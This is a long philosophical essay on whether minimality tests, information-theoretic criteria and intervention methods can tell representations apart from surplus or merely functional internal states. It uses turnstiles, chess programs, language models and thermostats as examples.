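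Some differences between the patterns also become functional. If one copy is already wrong just after the rewriting, the next vote fails if that copy stays wrong and at least one of the others flips, or if it flips back and both of the others flip. The probability is 0.99 × 0.0199 + 0.01 × 0.0001, or about 0.0197, which is 66 times the usual risk. If we group patterns by the probabilities of later outputs, as Shalizi and Crutchfield group pasts, the eight patterns reduce to four groups, one for each possible number of 1s. The number of copies that disagree is now functional, though it is still surplus which copy disagrees.

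I don't think this dependence on noise is a defect, because the failure rate is a fact about the machine and its environment. In an environment so noisy that *p* = 0.5, the formula also gives 0.5, so voting doesn't improve reliability and the same three copies have no function.

However, "smallest" has to mean smallest among machines whose parts are as unreliable as the original's. If the comparison allows perfect parts, one flawless digit can replace all three copies, and the redundancy is surplus again. This restriction brings facts about materials into a test meant to ignore them. The copies also show that a functional part need not add new content. The second and third protect the distinction between odd and even, which is all the machine has to track about the visitors.

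### How close is close enough

Exact equivalence is a strict standard. In a brain, hardly any two states can have exactly the same consequences, so an exact test would find almost nothing surplus. Statisticians have a similar problem with the *minimal sufficient statistic*, a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to some quantity and nothing unnecessary. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, reports that most probability distributions lack an exact one, and presents the *information bottleneck* as a way to relax the requirement.

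Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code for one signal that preserves as much information as possible about another. Let X be what a system receives, Y what it needs to predict, and T its internal summary of X. The *mutual information* I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. The method looks for the rule for assigning values of T to values of X that minimises

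I(T;X) − βI(T;Y).

The first term penalizes the information T retains about the input, and the second rewards the information T provides about Y. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explains that only compression matters when β is near 0, and that prediction takes priority as β grows without limit. The rule may assign values of T partly at random. T can never contain more information about Y than X does.

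Suppose a robot's sensor gives four equally common readings, for which the probability that the door ahead is open is 0, 10, 90 and 100%. Exact equivalence keeps all four readings apart, since no two of the probabilities are equal. Here is what the robot gains and pays if it merges them:

| Grouping of the readings | Bits retained about the reading | Bits about the door |
|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 2 | 0.766 |
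| Two pairs: 0 with 10%, 90 with 100% | 1 | 0.714 |
| All together | 0 | 0 |

Merging the readings into pairs halves the memory and loses about 0.05 bits of prediction. Of these three groupings, the single group is best when β is below about 1.4, the pairs are best between about 1.4 and 19.3, and separate readings are best above that. The difference between the 90% and 100% readings is therefore an implementation detail at β = 10 but functional at β = 30.

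An engineer might be able to set β for a robot by working out how much memory is worth using to avoid a collision. Setting it for an animal would mean weighing the energy used for storage against the harm that mistakes do to survival, and the result is unlikely to be precise. A researcher who instead tries several values and keeps the one that gives sensible-looking groups learns little about the animal from those groups. The charge of arbitrariness seems to me most justified for the choice of tolerance, at least until someone measures that energy use and harm.

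The choice of closeness measure also matters. If a house catches fire one night in 10,000, an empty plastic case on the ceiling matches a working smoke alarm on 99.99% of nights, so the two are nearly equivalent by average error. Mutual information is the better measure here, because the empty case carries no information about fires.

A fixed tolerance also brings back the problem of the green ticket. If we may merge readings whose probabilities differ by up to 10 percentage points, we can merge 0% with 10%, and 10% with 20%, but not 0% with 20%. Several groupings may then be equally small.

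### States, parts and descriptions

So far the smallest machine has mostly meant the one with the fewest states. Engineers often care more about the number of parts, and computer scientists about the length of the shortest description. These measures can rank two machines with the same behaviour differently.

Suppose a lamp must stay dark for the first three visitors and be lit from the fourth onwards. One design has two toggles that together count from 0 to 3, and a latch, a switch that stays on once triggered. When the fourth visitor's pulse takes the toggles from 3 back to 0, the latch turns on and lights the lamp. The toggles keep counting after that, but this no longer affects the lamp. A second design adds a gate that blocks further pulses once the latch is on.

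| Measure | Toggles keep counting | Gate stops them |
|---|---|---|
| States the machine can reach | 8 | 5 |
| Parts, apart from the lamp | 3 | 4 |
| Length as a list of connections | 4 lines | 6 lines |
| Length as a table of states | 8 lines | 5 lines |

Adding the gate reduces the number of states but increases the number of parts. Either machine can have the shorter description, depending on the language used to describe them. The number of parts also depends on which parts are available, since a mechanic might replace everything with one toothed wheel that turns four notches and jams.

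The minimality proposal is right to count states, because it concerns distinctions between states. In the first design, the toggles keep distinguishing the fifth visitor from the sixth, although nothing ever depends on the difference. Choosing the machine with the fewest parts would keep this surplus distinction. So pressure to save parts, whether from cost-cutting or natural selection, need not remove surplus states, and in this example it would preserve them.

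Which machine counts as smallest also depends on which kinds of machine are allowed. The previous section's nondeterministic automata were smaller than the deterministic ones, and *Nondeterminism subject to output commitment in combinatorial filters* (2022) finds a similar difference in size for robot filters.

For exact prediction, the causal states are smallest both in number and in the average information they store. When prediction is approximate, the model with the fewest states can differ from the one that stores the least information. There are also different ways to measure stored information. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) replaces I(T;X), the information T carries about X, with the entropy of T, which also counts information unrelated to X. If T is just the result of a fair coin toss independent of X, the original measure is zero and the newer one is a full bit.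 There is reason to prefer I(T;X) for measuring what a system retains about its surroundings, and entropy for measuring how much memory it needs.

### The lookup table

All these choices leave out how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) made that gap famous with a machine that holds conversations by typing. For every opening remark a person could type, programmers store one sensible reply, then another for each possible response to that reply, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine finds the stored conversation that matches the one so far and types the next line. It would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking.

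A program that reasons its way to each reply, but always arrives at the one in the tree, gives the same outputs as the tree for every sequence of inputs in the range. The two therefore have the same minimal machine. Minimisation merges any branches of the tree that continue identically, and it merges the reasoning program's states on the same principle. The result shows which conversations call for the same further replies, but not whether the original machine worked out its replies or looked them up.

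Much smaller programs raise the same difficulty. *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?*, a blog post about emulators, gives the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Another program could return *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For *n* = 100, the first performs 99 additions and the second performs one addition, one multiplication and one division. A third could look up 5,050 in a table. If we count only the question and the answer, a minimal machine needs no memory from one question to the next, and all three programs reduce to it. That machine has no running total, even though the first program's running total is one of the best candidates for a representation in computing. I think this case is more damaging than Aunt Bertha's, because nobody can dismiss it as fantasy.

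The usual objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, the machine needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a merely possible machine is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. The same reply works against minimality as a *definition* of representation, but it has less force against minimality as a working method for studying brains and robots, none of which could store that many strings.

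Small lookup tables are common, however. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, asks why a calculator might be especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1, and suggests that explaining this would require knowing whether the machine stores some answers in advance. Many people know 7 × 8 by heart but have to work out 17 × 8. An investigator can't assume that a system always calculates or always looks up its answers.

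Measuring size by description length does not rescue the test, because the shortest way of producing a behaviour can be quite unlike the way a given system produces it. A reasoning program is tiny beside a table of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, so the smallest equivalent would be some compact program and not the table. But the table is the system being investigated, and the compact program's intermediate steps do not occur in it.

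*Behaviorism and psychologism* gives a different reply, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. That may be a good answer about intelligence, but it doesn't help here, because the reasoning program is stipulated to give the same replies as the machine.

### Same outputs or same procedure

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, thought that a model of the mind should do more than match people's answers. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure. Buller explains in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that using the same procedure means that each intermediate state of one procedure corresponds to exactly one intermediate state of the other, and that whenever the first moves from one state to another, the second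 moves between the corresponding states.

Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be calculating

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*,

but the programmer might have written the last term as 2*n* − *n*. The outputs agree for every *n*. Flanagan was willing to accept both formulas as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about which states it passes through, and this seems right if the aim is to explain the computer and not just to predict it.

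We also can't assume that a brain uses the most economical procedure. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg that Buller describes, people saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to judge whether it had been on the list. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, so they seemed to be scanning it in memory. But the digit's position in the list made no difference to the time, which suggests that they scanned to the end even after finding a match. A search that stopped at the match would give the same answers with less work, so an investigator who preferred the economical procedure on principle would have chosen the wrong one.

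A defender of the minimality test can reply, as with Marr's algorithms, that "behaviour" should cover more than final answers, starting with timing. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn compares procedures by how their use of time or memory changes with the input. The program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* takes more steps as *n* grows, while the formula always takes three. The total time is less informative because it depends on the speed of the machine. Pylyshyn considers a match in these patterns necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

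Buller points out that errors are already outputs. If a child regularly forgets to carry when adding, every weakly equivalent model must make the same mistakes, so the mistakes cannot decide between those models. The definition of behaviour also covers learning, provided the range includes lessons, because a pupil who does better after a lesson is giving different outputs after a longer history of inputs.

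Additions of this kind keep the test as it was, but they don't rule out a lookup table. Programmers could store a delay beside each reply, so that the table pauses exactly as long as the reasoning program does. A larger table could include the effects of lessons. Pylyshyn anticipates this use of delays and argues that a model that merely produced pairs of answers and times would not adequately model the process, however well the pairs fitted the data. He treats reaction time as an *index* of the work going on inside, not as one more output to reproduce. People's reaction times can also mislead. In experiments on mental imagery, someone who takes the task to be imagining a real event may reproduce the time they believe the event would take. The delay then shows what the person knows about the event rather than how mental images work.

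If timing is evidence about a system's internal workings, it needs interpretation. Buller imagines a theory on which, of two problems, the one people solve faster takes more steps. A defender of the theory can always suggest that those steps run on faster neurons. Buller concludes that timing can decide between procedures only if each kind of computational step corresponds to some kind of brain state and the rival theories specify the correspondence. This is a strong demand, and it makes the evidence about procedure depend on neuroscience.

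Finally, we can count the internal steps as behaviour by treating the signals that pass between a system's parts as outputs and looking for the smallest machine that matches those as well. The running total then becomes functional, because the result of the next addition depends on it, and the table no longer matches the adding program. The mathematics is the same as when we connected the printer to the turnstile, but now somebody has to open the system and decide which internal signals to list as outputs before minimality is useful.

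Block considers a similar attempt to save the behavioural test for intelligence by also requiring that the machine avoid a search that grows exponentially. He answers that adding any condition on internal processing means conceding that behaviour alone does not settle whether a machine is intelligent. A behaviourist cannot accept this, but a defender of minimality can, because the two-step proposal does not limit behaviour to what an outsider can see. The defender must, however, give up the claim that a system's overall behaviour reveals its representations. The test still removes surplus differences, but only relative to a list of signals. If the list contains every internal signal, as in the example of the engineer's voltmeter, no difference is surplus.

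Pylyshyn offers a way to decide where to stop. An operation counts as basic, and belongs to the fixed machinery, only if it does not change in a rational way with what the person believes or wants. If it does, it must contain further steps that involve representations. This criterion is useful for people, and perhaps for some animals, but not for a turnstile, which has no beliefs or desires.

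## When a functional difference is also a representation

Once an investigator has settled on a behaviour and a list of signals, the minimality test separates functional differences from surplus ones. Some functional differences are clearly not representations. The turnstile's gear ratio, for example, affects the behaviour but isn't about anything. A pair of gears connects the arm to the counter's wheel, and each person moves the wheel by one tooth. With a different pair, each person would move it by two, the counter would alternate between 0 and 2, and the lamp would never light.

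A fuse in the lamp's supply is a more awkward example. If power surges are among the possible inputs, the minimal machine needs a third state besides "odd" and "even", because after a surge the lamp stays dark however many people pass. The difference between a whole fuse and a blown one is just as functional as the difference between odd and even. Few people would say the fuse represents anything, but it is hard to explain why not.

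### Information, use and error

Geiger and colleagues apply three criteria from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Harding wanted a way to test claims about what language models represent. In short, a state represents a property only if it carries information about that property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

The gear ratio fails the information condition because it is constant, and a constant cannot carry information about how many people have passed. The counter meets the condition as long as it is reliable. But suppose each person has a 1% chance of not producing a pulse, and nobody resets the counter. After *n* people, the probability that the lamp is right is (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, which is about 91% after ten people, 57% after 100 and barely above 50% after 300. By then the counter carries almost no information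 about whether the number of people is odd. Its two functional conditions remain distinct, because moving it from 0 to 1 still reverses the lamp. A difference can therefore remain functional after it has stopped carrying the relevant information.

Carrying information is not enough to make a functional difference a representation, because far too many things carry information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without involving any cognitive system.

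Harding proposes testing for use by removing information instead of a part. The experimenter changes the internal state so that it carries less information about the property, leaves its information about everything else alone, and checks whether the system performs its task worse. Suppose again that the turnstile stores its count as two binary digits and that only the last digit controls the lamp. If we set the last digit by tossing a coin, the lamp has a 50% chance of being wrong from then on. Setting the first digit that way doesn't affect the lamp. So the machine uses the information about whether the count is odd or even, but not the rest of the information about the count modulo 4.

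The instruction to leave everything else alone is essential. Scrambling both digits would make the lamp fail, but that would not show that the machine used the full count modulo 4, because the scrambling also destroys the information about odd and even. If we hold that information fixed, only the first digit is left to scramble. Taken literally, the instruction is too strict, because nobody can destroy the information about odd and even while preserving the remainder modulo 4, which includes it. Harding accepts that experimenters can control for only a limited set of properties, chosen to suit the explanations they want to compare. In a test of the last digit, it is sensible to control for the information that the first digit adds.

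The damage must also be of the right kind. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should bring each to about 50%. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, it may perform worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural. Similarly, a blown fuse makes the turnstile's lamp wrong about half the time, as often as a coin toss would be. But the blown fuse also stops the lamp from changing between visitors, whereas scrambling only the count would not.

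The remaining condition is that error must be possible. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts information, which is always true, with representation, which may be false. Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the state and see whether the output improves. Suppose five people have passed but one pulse failed to register, so the counter is in state 0 and the lamp is dark. Moving the counter to 1 lights the lamp, which should be lit after five people, so the counter had misrepresented the number as even. By the same test, the fault that took the counter from 0 to 3 on a single pulse produced no misrepresentation, because moving the counter to 1 would not have improved the output.

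Harding applies the same reasoning to an imagined case in which the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The model may do this because an internal state misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb. If so, pushing that state towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

A measure of information alone would not reveal errors of this kind. After one missed pulse, the lamp is lit for even numbers and dark for odd ones, but anyone who knew about the fault could still read off the right answer every time. Baker and colleagues describe how people wearing prism glasses that flip the image reach for objects on the wrong side, although their visual systems carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

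It can be harder to say what a state was wrong about. If someone jumps over the turnstile's arm without producing a pulse, the counter is wrong about the number of people but right about the number of pulses. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases, in which the mechanism works properly but the environment is what Harding calls "uncooperative", are misrepresentations. Harding avoids much of this dispute by stipulating the task, so that if the lamp has to track people, the counter is wrong.

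*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general, and so less useful in explanations. Its own criteria omit misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. It may well be possible to recognise a representation before seeing it go wrong. But without a task, there is no obvious reason to say that the turnstile's counter tracks people rather than pulses, since the states and transitions are the same either way.

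### Four aspects and three levels

Baker and colleagues make a finer distinction than Harding's between information and use. They separate four aspects: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that a later stage could easily read, and whether the system actually uses it. Some additions to the turnstile show that a state can have some of these aspects without the others. Suppose someone adds an unconnected copy of the last digit, and a paper tape that is punched once for each person.

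| Item | Carries information | Useful for the lamp | Usable format | Actually used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| First digit | yes | no | yes | no |
| Unconnected copy of the last digit | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Paper tape | yes | yes | no, someone must count the holes | no |

Baker and colleagues group existing concepts of representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state only has to carry information, so all four items qualify. At Level 2, the information must be useful for a goal, in a usable format, or both, depending on the researcher. The unconnected copy qualifies even when both are required. At Level 3, the state must causally affect behaviour or a later stage of processing, and only the last digit qualifies.

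A minimality test presupposes Level 3, so it is incompatible with Level 1 as an account of representation and with the Level 2 idea that *potential* use is enough. The minimal machine would not include the unconnected copy, however easily an observer could read it. Baker and colleagues do not regard the higher levels as better, and point out that each level suits different research. For example, an engineer connecting a robotic arm to a patient's brain needs signals that a decoder can read, whether or not the brain currently uses them.

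An analysis that ignores format can miss much of what a system does. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but identifying it takes a great deal of further processing. Baker and colleagues explain later visual areas as turning this information into a format that is easier to use. A minimal machine has states but no formats, so a system that stores "odd" in a single digit and one that spreads it over ten encrypted digits have the same minimal equivalent. Someone studying what the visual system does between the retina and recognition would therefore learn little from its minimal machine.

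In one respect, a minimality test can do better than Level 3 as Baker and colleagues describe it. They consider someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. The memory does not yet help the person understand or respond to anyone, so a researcher who required current causal influence would overlook it. But if the test's inputs include language lessons, having the memory makes a functional difference.

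Level 3 does not settle content either. Scientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and controls the snap at prey. Baker and colleagues say that scientists still debate whether its activity means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". They add that a stroke could also change how the frog catches prey, but not because the damage had any content. To support a claim about content, an intervention must change behaviour in the way the content would lead us to expect.

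### What a representation is supposed to do

William Ramsey argues that many scientists now call almost any internal state that matters a representation. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he imagines an explanation of some mental ability that does without representations but presumably still describes internal states that respond to inputs and help cause outputs. If every such state is a representation, this explanation is representational too, and the claim that minds use representations could never be false. Ramsey compares the situation to astronomy after Copernicus, when astronomers kept the solid celestial spheres even though the stars no longer needed anything to carry them around the Earth.

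Ramsey's *job description challenge* is a good argument against treating every functional difference as a representation. The challenge is to say what a state does in a system that makes it a representation rather than, for example, a relay. Ward (2026) stresses that Ramsey separates this from the further question of what the state represents. On Ramsey's view, a state's content has to matter to how the system works, or to the best explanation of how it works.

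The fuse shows why such a requirement is needed. If its task is to protect the lamp, it seems to meet all three of Harding's conditions. A blown fuse carries information that the current was too high, the circuit relies on that connection, and an old fuse can blow when there has been no surge. Harding does not present the conditions as strictly necessary and sufficient, so the fuse does not refute them, but they leave something out. Ramsey could answer that attributing content to the fuse adds nothing, because the explanation is complete once we say that the current melts the wire and the gap stops the current.

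Ramsey uses similar examples against accounts on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. *Representation Re-construed* repeats two of them. Such accounts imply that a gun's firing pin represents whether someone has pulled the trigger, and that rusting iron represents the presence of water and oxygen. The paper agrees that these results are absurd, but doubts that cognitive scientists use the word "representation" as loosely as Ramsey supposes.

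Ward suggests an extra requirement for *directive* states, which specify what to do instead of describing how things are. Such a state is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours of the system. The fuse does badly on this test because melting and breaking the circuit are the same event. The turnstile's last digit does little better because it always controls the same lamp in the same way. On Ramsey's view, it is probably a relay too. A rat's record of its location in a maze is a much stronger candidate because the rat can use it to find food one day and escape the next.

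### Relations that explain success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defends a more generous view. A purely neural account might explain why certain cells make an arm move, but we also want to know why the movement suits the surroundings. Shea argues that content explains this by connecting brain activity to the things outside the brain that the animal responds to and acts on.

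The account begins with a *task function*, an outcome that a system achieves in varied circumstances and that a process such as learning or natural selection has stabilised. The next step is to find a relation between internal states and the world that explains how the system achieves this outcome. The relation may be a correlation or a structural correspondence, like the one between a map and the places it shows. The relation must also be *exploitable*. Harding explains that a correlation is exploitable when it holds across a range of values and for a single underlying reason, which rules out coincidences.

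This rules out many of the arbitrary mappings that cause trouble for simpler accounts. We can pair the turnstile's four states with the four seasons, but the pairing plays no part in making the lamp right. Nor does the bedside lamp with a pull cord count as representing whether the number of tugs is odd, since the user just pulls until the light is on and success does not depend on keeping track of that. In the turnstile, by contrast, the guard relies on the lamp to send visitors alternately to two doors. The correlation with pulses helps only because pulses usually go with people, so Shea's approach would favour "people" as the content. That conclusion depends on a fact about the machine's task that a table of states and transitions does not contain.

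### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks no such fact picks out a single correct content. *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises the argument of her 2025 book. In her view, vehicles are real, and a scientific theory can describe the functions they compute, the procedures they follow and what they normally correlate with in the environment. She holds that these facts already explain why the system succeeds. Saying that a state represents an edge or a fly adds a *gloss*, an informal description that scientists choose because it suits their purposes.

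In the frog's normal environment, flies, food and small dark moving things all correlate with the state that triggers a snap. Egan thinks a scientist may say "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its ecosystem, "food" when explaining how snapping helps it survive, or "small dark moving thing" when explaining the mechanism. The choice affects what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a pellet, the state is wrong on the first description and right on the third. Similarly, when the person vaults over the turnstile, whether the counter is wrong depends on whether we describe it as tracking people or pulses, even though the mechanical facts are the same either way.

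Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends entirely on our interests. Orlandi also questions Egan's claim that the same state could have had different content in another system. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but what it measures in a given system may still be a fact about that system.

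Some of this disagreement is smaller than it looks. Egan does not accept just any description of the frog's state, and all three descriptions pick out things that correlate with it. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, presents the gloss as a way of marketing research, governed only by pragmatic principles, which seems too harsh given the role of these correlations. The real dispute is over whether further facts about the frog narrow the three descriptions to one.

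Another objection is that scientists cannot find the vehicles without first assigning content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that experimenters usually begin with something like a feature of a stimulus, look for neural signals that correlate with it, and then revise their ideas about both the signal and its content. They may start with the firing rate of one cell and end up with the timing of firing across a whole population. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, accepts this description but distinguishes the correlated feature from the content. Egan holds that the correlation is part of the theory, and that a provisional content can help scientists find a vehicle without being essential to it.

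Automata theory gives Egan some support, because partition refinement needs only a machine's table of states and outputs and can be done without saying what any state is about. Mace and Roskies have a stronger case about brains, because neuroscientists do not have a full table of a brain's states and have to decide which signals to record before they can test anything.

### A habit that no part contains

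The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example in which it is useful to attribute content to a system although nothing in the system seems to carry that content. In his 1978 essay collection *Brainstorms*, he recalls the designer of a chess program complaining that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps opponents, who can expect to chase the queen around the board. The rival program contains many explicit representations, but none has a content like "bring the queen out early".

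Suppose a chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores positions higher when its pieces can reach more squares. From the centre of an empty board, a queen can reach 27 squares, a rook 14, a bishop 13 and a knight 8. Developing the queen will often raise the score more than developing another piece, so the queen tends to come out early, even though the scoring rule has no term for queens or openings.

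Every program with the same behaviour has the habit, even a lookup table, so the habit is not an implementation detail. It is not a functional difference between the program's states either, because the program always has it. No internal state is present when the program favours an early queen and absent when it does not. In this respect, the habit resembles the gear ratio. An experimenter could give less weight to the number of reachable squares, which might keep the queen at home for longer, but this would also change how the program uses its knights and bishops. The intervention would therefore not meet Harding's requirement to leave everything else alone.

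Another program might have a setting for how soon to develop the queen, which it changes according to the results of its games. Two copies with different settings would play different openings. The setting carries information about past results, the program uses it, and an unlucky run of games could leave it at a bad value. The setting is therefore a plausible representational vehicle, even if this program currently plays the same moves as the first one.

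In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list. "It brings its queen out early" meets this standard because it helps predict many games in a few words. So a real pattern in behaviour does not need a vehicle of its own. Dennett thought that much of our talk about beliefs works this way. Orlandi reports that Egan, too, thinks everyday talk of beliefs makes no commitment about how the brain realises them. Orlandi replies that such talk must still pick out the right causes, since the belief that it is raining has different effects from the hope that it is raining.

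In the first chess program, the scoring rule and the search cause the early queen moves, and they also produce the rest of its play. An opponent can reasonably say that the program believes in early queen moves, and even that the belief is mistaken, but no part of the program represents this belief. Dennett did not reject vehicles in general. Geiger and colleagues quote his remark, also from 1978, that a vehicle's content "is and must be a function of its function in the system".

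### Why a minimal machine makes no mistakes

Suppose a worn tooth in the turnstile makes the wheel slip from 3 past 0 to 1. From the first visitor onwards, the counter runs 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The lamp is right for the first three visitors, wrong for the next three, and so on. Partition refinement can no longer merge any of the four states, so the broken machine has more functional differences than the working one. States 1 and 3, for example, used to differ only in surplus ways, but now a pulse turns the lamp off in state 1 and leaves it on in state 3.

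The worn turnstile's minimal equivalent reproduces the lamp's behaviour exactly, including the wrong signal for the fourth visitor. Nothing in that machine marks the signal as wrong. To call it a mistake, we have to compare it with the two-state machine, which describes the worn turnstile's behaviour less accurately.

Geiger and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a neural network that matches a simple circuit except on one pair of inputs. A more complicated circuit could match the network on every input, and relative to that circuit the network makes no error. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we have a reason to prefer the simpler circuit. They suggest that the larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, or that simpler descriptions might generally predict better. Correction is the more convincing reason for the turnstile,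 because its owner will replace the worn wheel when the guard complains. Simplicity is less help, because the two-state description now predicts the lamp incorrectly about half the time.

A defender of minimality could apply the test to the turnstile's intended behaviour instead of its actual behaviour. The two-state machine would then be the right answer, and the worn turnstile would fail to match it. But the standard of correctness would come from the intention rather than the minimisation.

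The test therefore provides most of what Harding's use condition requires, because it identifies which differences between states can affect the outputs. It does not show whether a change makes the outputs better or worse, whether the counter represents people or pulses, or when the counter is wrong. Those answers depend on the machine's task. Anyone who claims the counter represents something has to establish that task from the machine's design or history or, if Egan is right about content, partly from the purposes of whoever is explaining the machine.

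## Do thermostats and other controllers contain models?

A controller is a device that keeps a quantity near a target. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools to 20° and off when it warms to 21°. At 20.5° the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, so the minimal equivalent has two states, and the difference between them is functional. That doesn't settle whether the thermostat contains a *model* of the room, because a model is usually more than a single representing state. It has parts that relate to one another roughly as the parts of the thing modelled do, so someone can use it to predict what will happen.

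In "Without models", a 2009 post on the internet forum LessWrong, Richard Kennaway argued that thermostats have no model of anything. By a model he meant internal signals that relate to one another as the corresponding properties outside do. Engineers sometimes build controllers with such signals, but a thermostat doesn't need them. Its designer has to understand rooms well enough to make the heating come on when it is cold, but the thermostat doesn't contain that understanding. It also has no sensor for sunshine through the window. Similarly, a simple cruise control has no sensor for hills and opens the throttle in proportion to the gap between the target speed and the actual speed. According to Kennaway, newcomers to control theory nearly always assume that a controller must contain a model of the process and must measure or predict whatever disturbs it.

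The commenter SilasBarta replied that a controller has a model of its environment whenever there is mutual information between them or, equivalently, whenever having the controller shortens the description of the environment. By this definition, a thermostat has a model, because its sensor reading carries a good deal of information about the room. Kennaway answered that this definition replaces models with mere correlation. One could call the bent metal strip in a thermostat a trivial model of the temperature, with one variable and no structure, but a thermometer has the same strip and controls nothing. The thermostat works because of its rule for switching on and off, which doesn't correspond to anything in the room.

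This is a good answer to SilasBarta, but the strip could still be a representation. In one of Kennaway's own exercises, a candle keeps the thermostat 5° warmer than the rest of the room, so the strip stays between 20° and 21° while the room stays between 15° and 16°. The strip can therefore be wrong about the room's temperature. It also normally carries information about that temperature, and the switch uses this information, so the strip meets all of Harding's conditions. A thermostat can probably represent the temperature without containing a model in Kennaway's sense.

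Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, proposes a more recent criterion related to SilasBarta's. A controller contains a model if the shortest program that describes the world becomes shorter once the controller's program is available. Ruffini proves that the more a controller simplifies the world's output, the less probable it is, under a prior that favours short programs, that the controller and the world share little information. A thermostat's program is so short that it can share only a few bits with the world, yet a thermostat flattens what would otherwise be a complicated temperature record. The theorem makes such pairs improbable under its prior but does not rule them out.

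Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, objected that even a rock is a model of the universe under some interpretation, so Kennaway's denial had no clear meaning. Someone replied that an engineer can look inside a device and tell whether it runs a model of its surroundings. That is often true, but it assumes that a model would be a recognisable part of the device.

### A controller with its model taken out

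Steve_Rayhawk attacked that assumption in the best objection in the thread. For a well-studied class of control problems, no controller can outperform a simple linear one, not even a controller with separate parts for Bayesian inference and for decisions. Given the current reading and target, anyone could also calculate either controller's internal state from the other's. Rayhawk asked whether the linear controller still lacks an implicit model just because no separate part of it expresses one.

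Here is a small case. An air conditioner can heat or cool a room. Let e be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target, u the number of degrees the machine adds during the next minute, and d the change due to the weather. The next reading is

e′ = e + u + d.

The weather's effect has a lasting part, such as a steady draught, which drifts over time, and a momentary part, such as a gust when someone opens the door. The explicit controller keeps an estimate b of the lasting part and repeats three steps:

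1. It outputs u = −e − b, which should bring the room exactly to the target.
2. A simulated room predicts the next reading, e + u + b.
3. When the real reading arrives, the controller adds half the difference between the reading and the prediction to b.

If the noise is normally distributed and the drift from one minute to the next has half the variance of the gusts, this is exact Bayesian updating once the controller has been running for a while. No other controller would have a smaller average squared error.

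But step 1 sets u so that the prediction is always e − e − b + b = 0, so step 3 only adds half of each reading to b. A second controller can do the same without a simulated room. It keeps a running sum s, adds half of each reading to it, and outputs −e − s. Engineers call this a proportional-integral controller, and it is one of the most common kinds. The table shows both controllers after a draught starts to cool the room by 4° a minute, with no gusts.

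| Minute | Reading e | Prediction by the simulated room | Estimate b, or running sum s | Output u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −3.5 | 4.5 |

To make its comparison, the explicit controller has to store e, u and b until the next reading. Any two histories that leave it with the same b lead to the same later outputs, whatever e and u were, so its minimal equivalent stores only b and is the second controller. The part an engineer would have labelled "model of the room" was therefore an implementation detail.

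The model was still a working part of the controller. If an experimenter changed the stored e but not the stored u, the prediction would no longer be 0 and the later outputs would change. The minimality test does not detect this because no sequence of readings puts the controller in that state. An experimenter can therefore find a model by intervening even when minimisation deletes it.

Those who agree with Kennaway should conclude that the absence of a part labelled "model" proves little, because the running sum approaches −4, the strength of a draught that no sensor measures. Kennaway denied that cruise controls contain anything even slightly like a model, but noted that some have an integral term. Those cruise controls track something besides the current speed, such as the pull of a long hill. Kennaway's denial does hold for on-off thermostats and purely proportional controllers.

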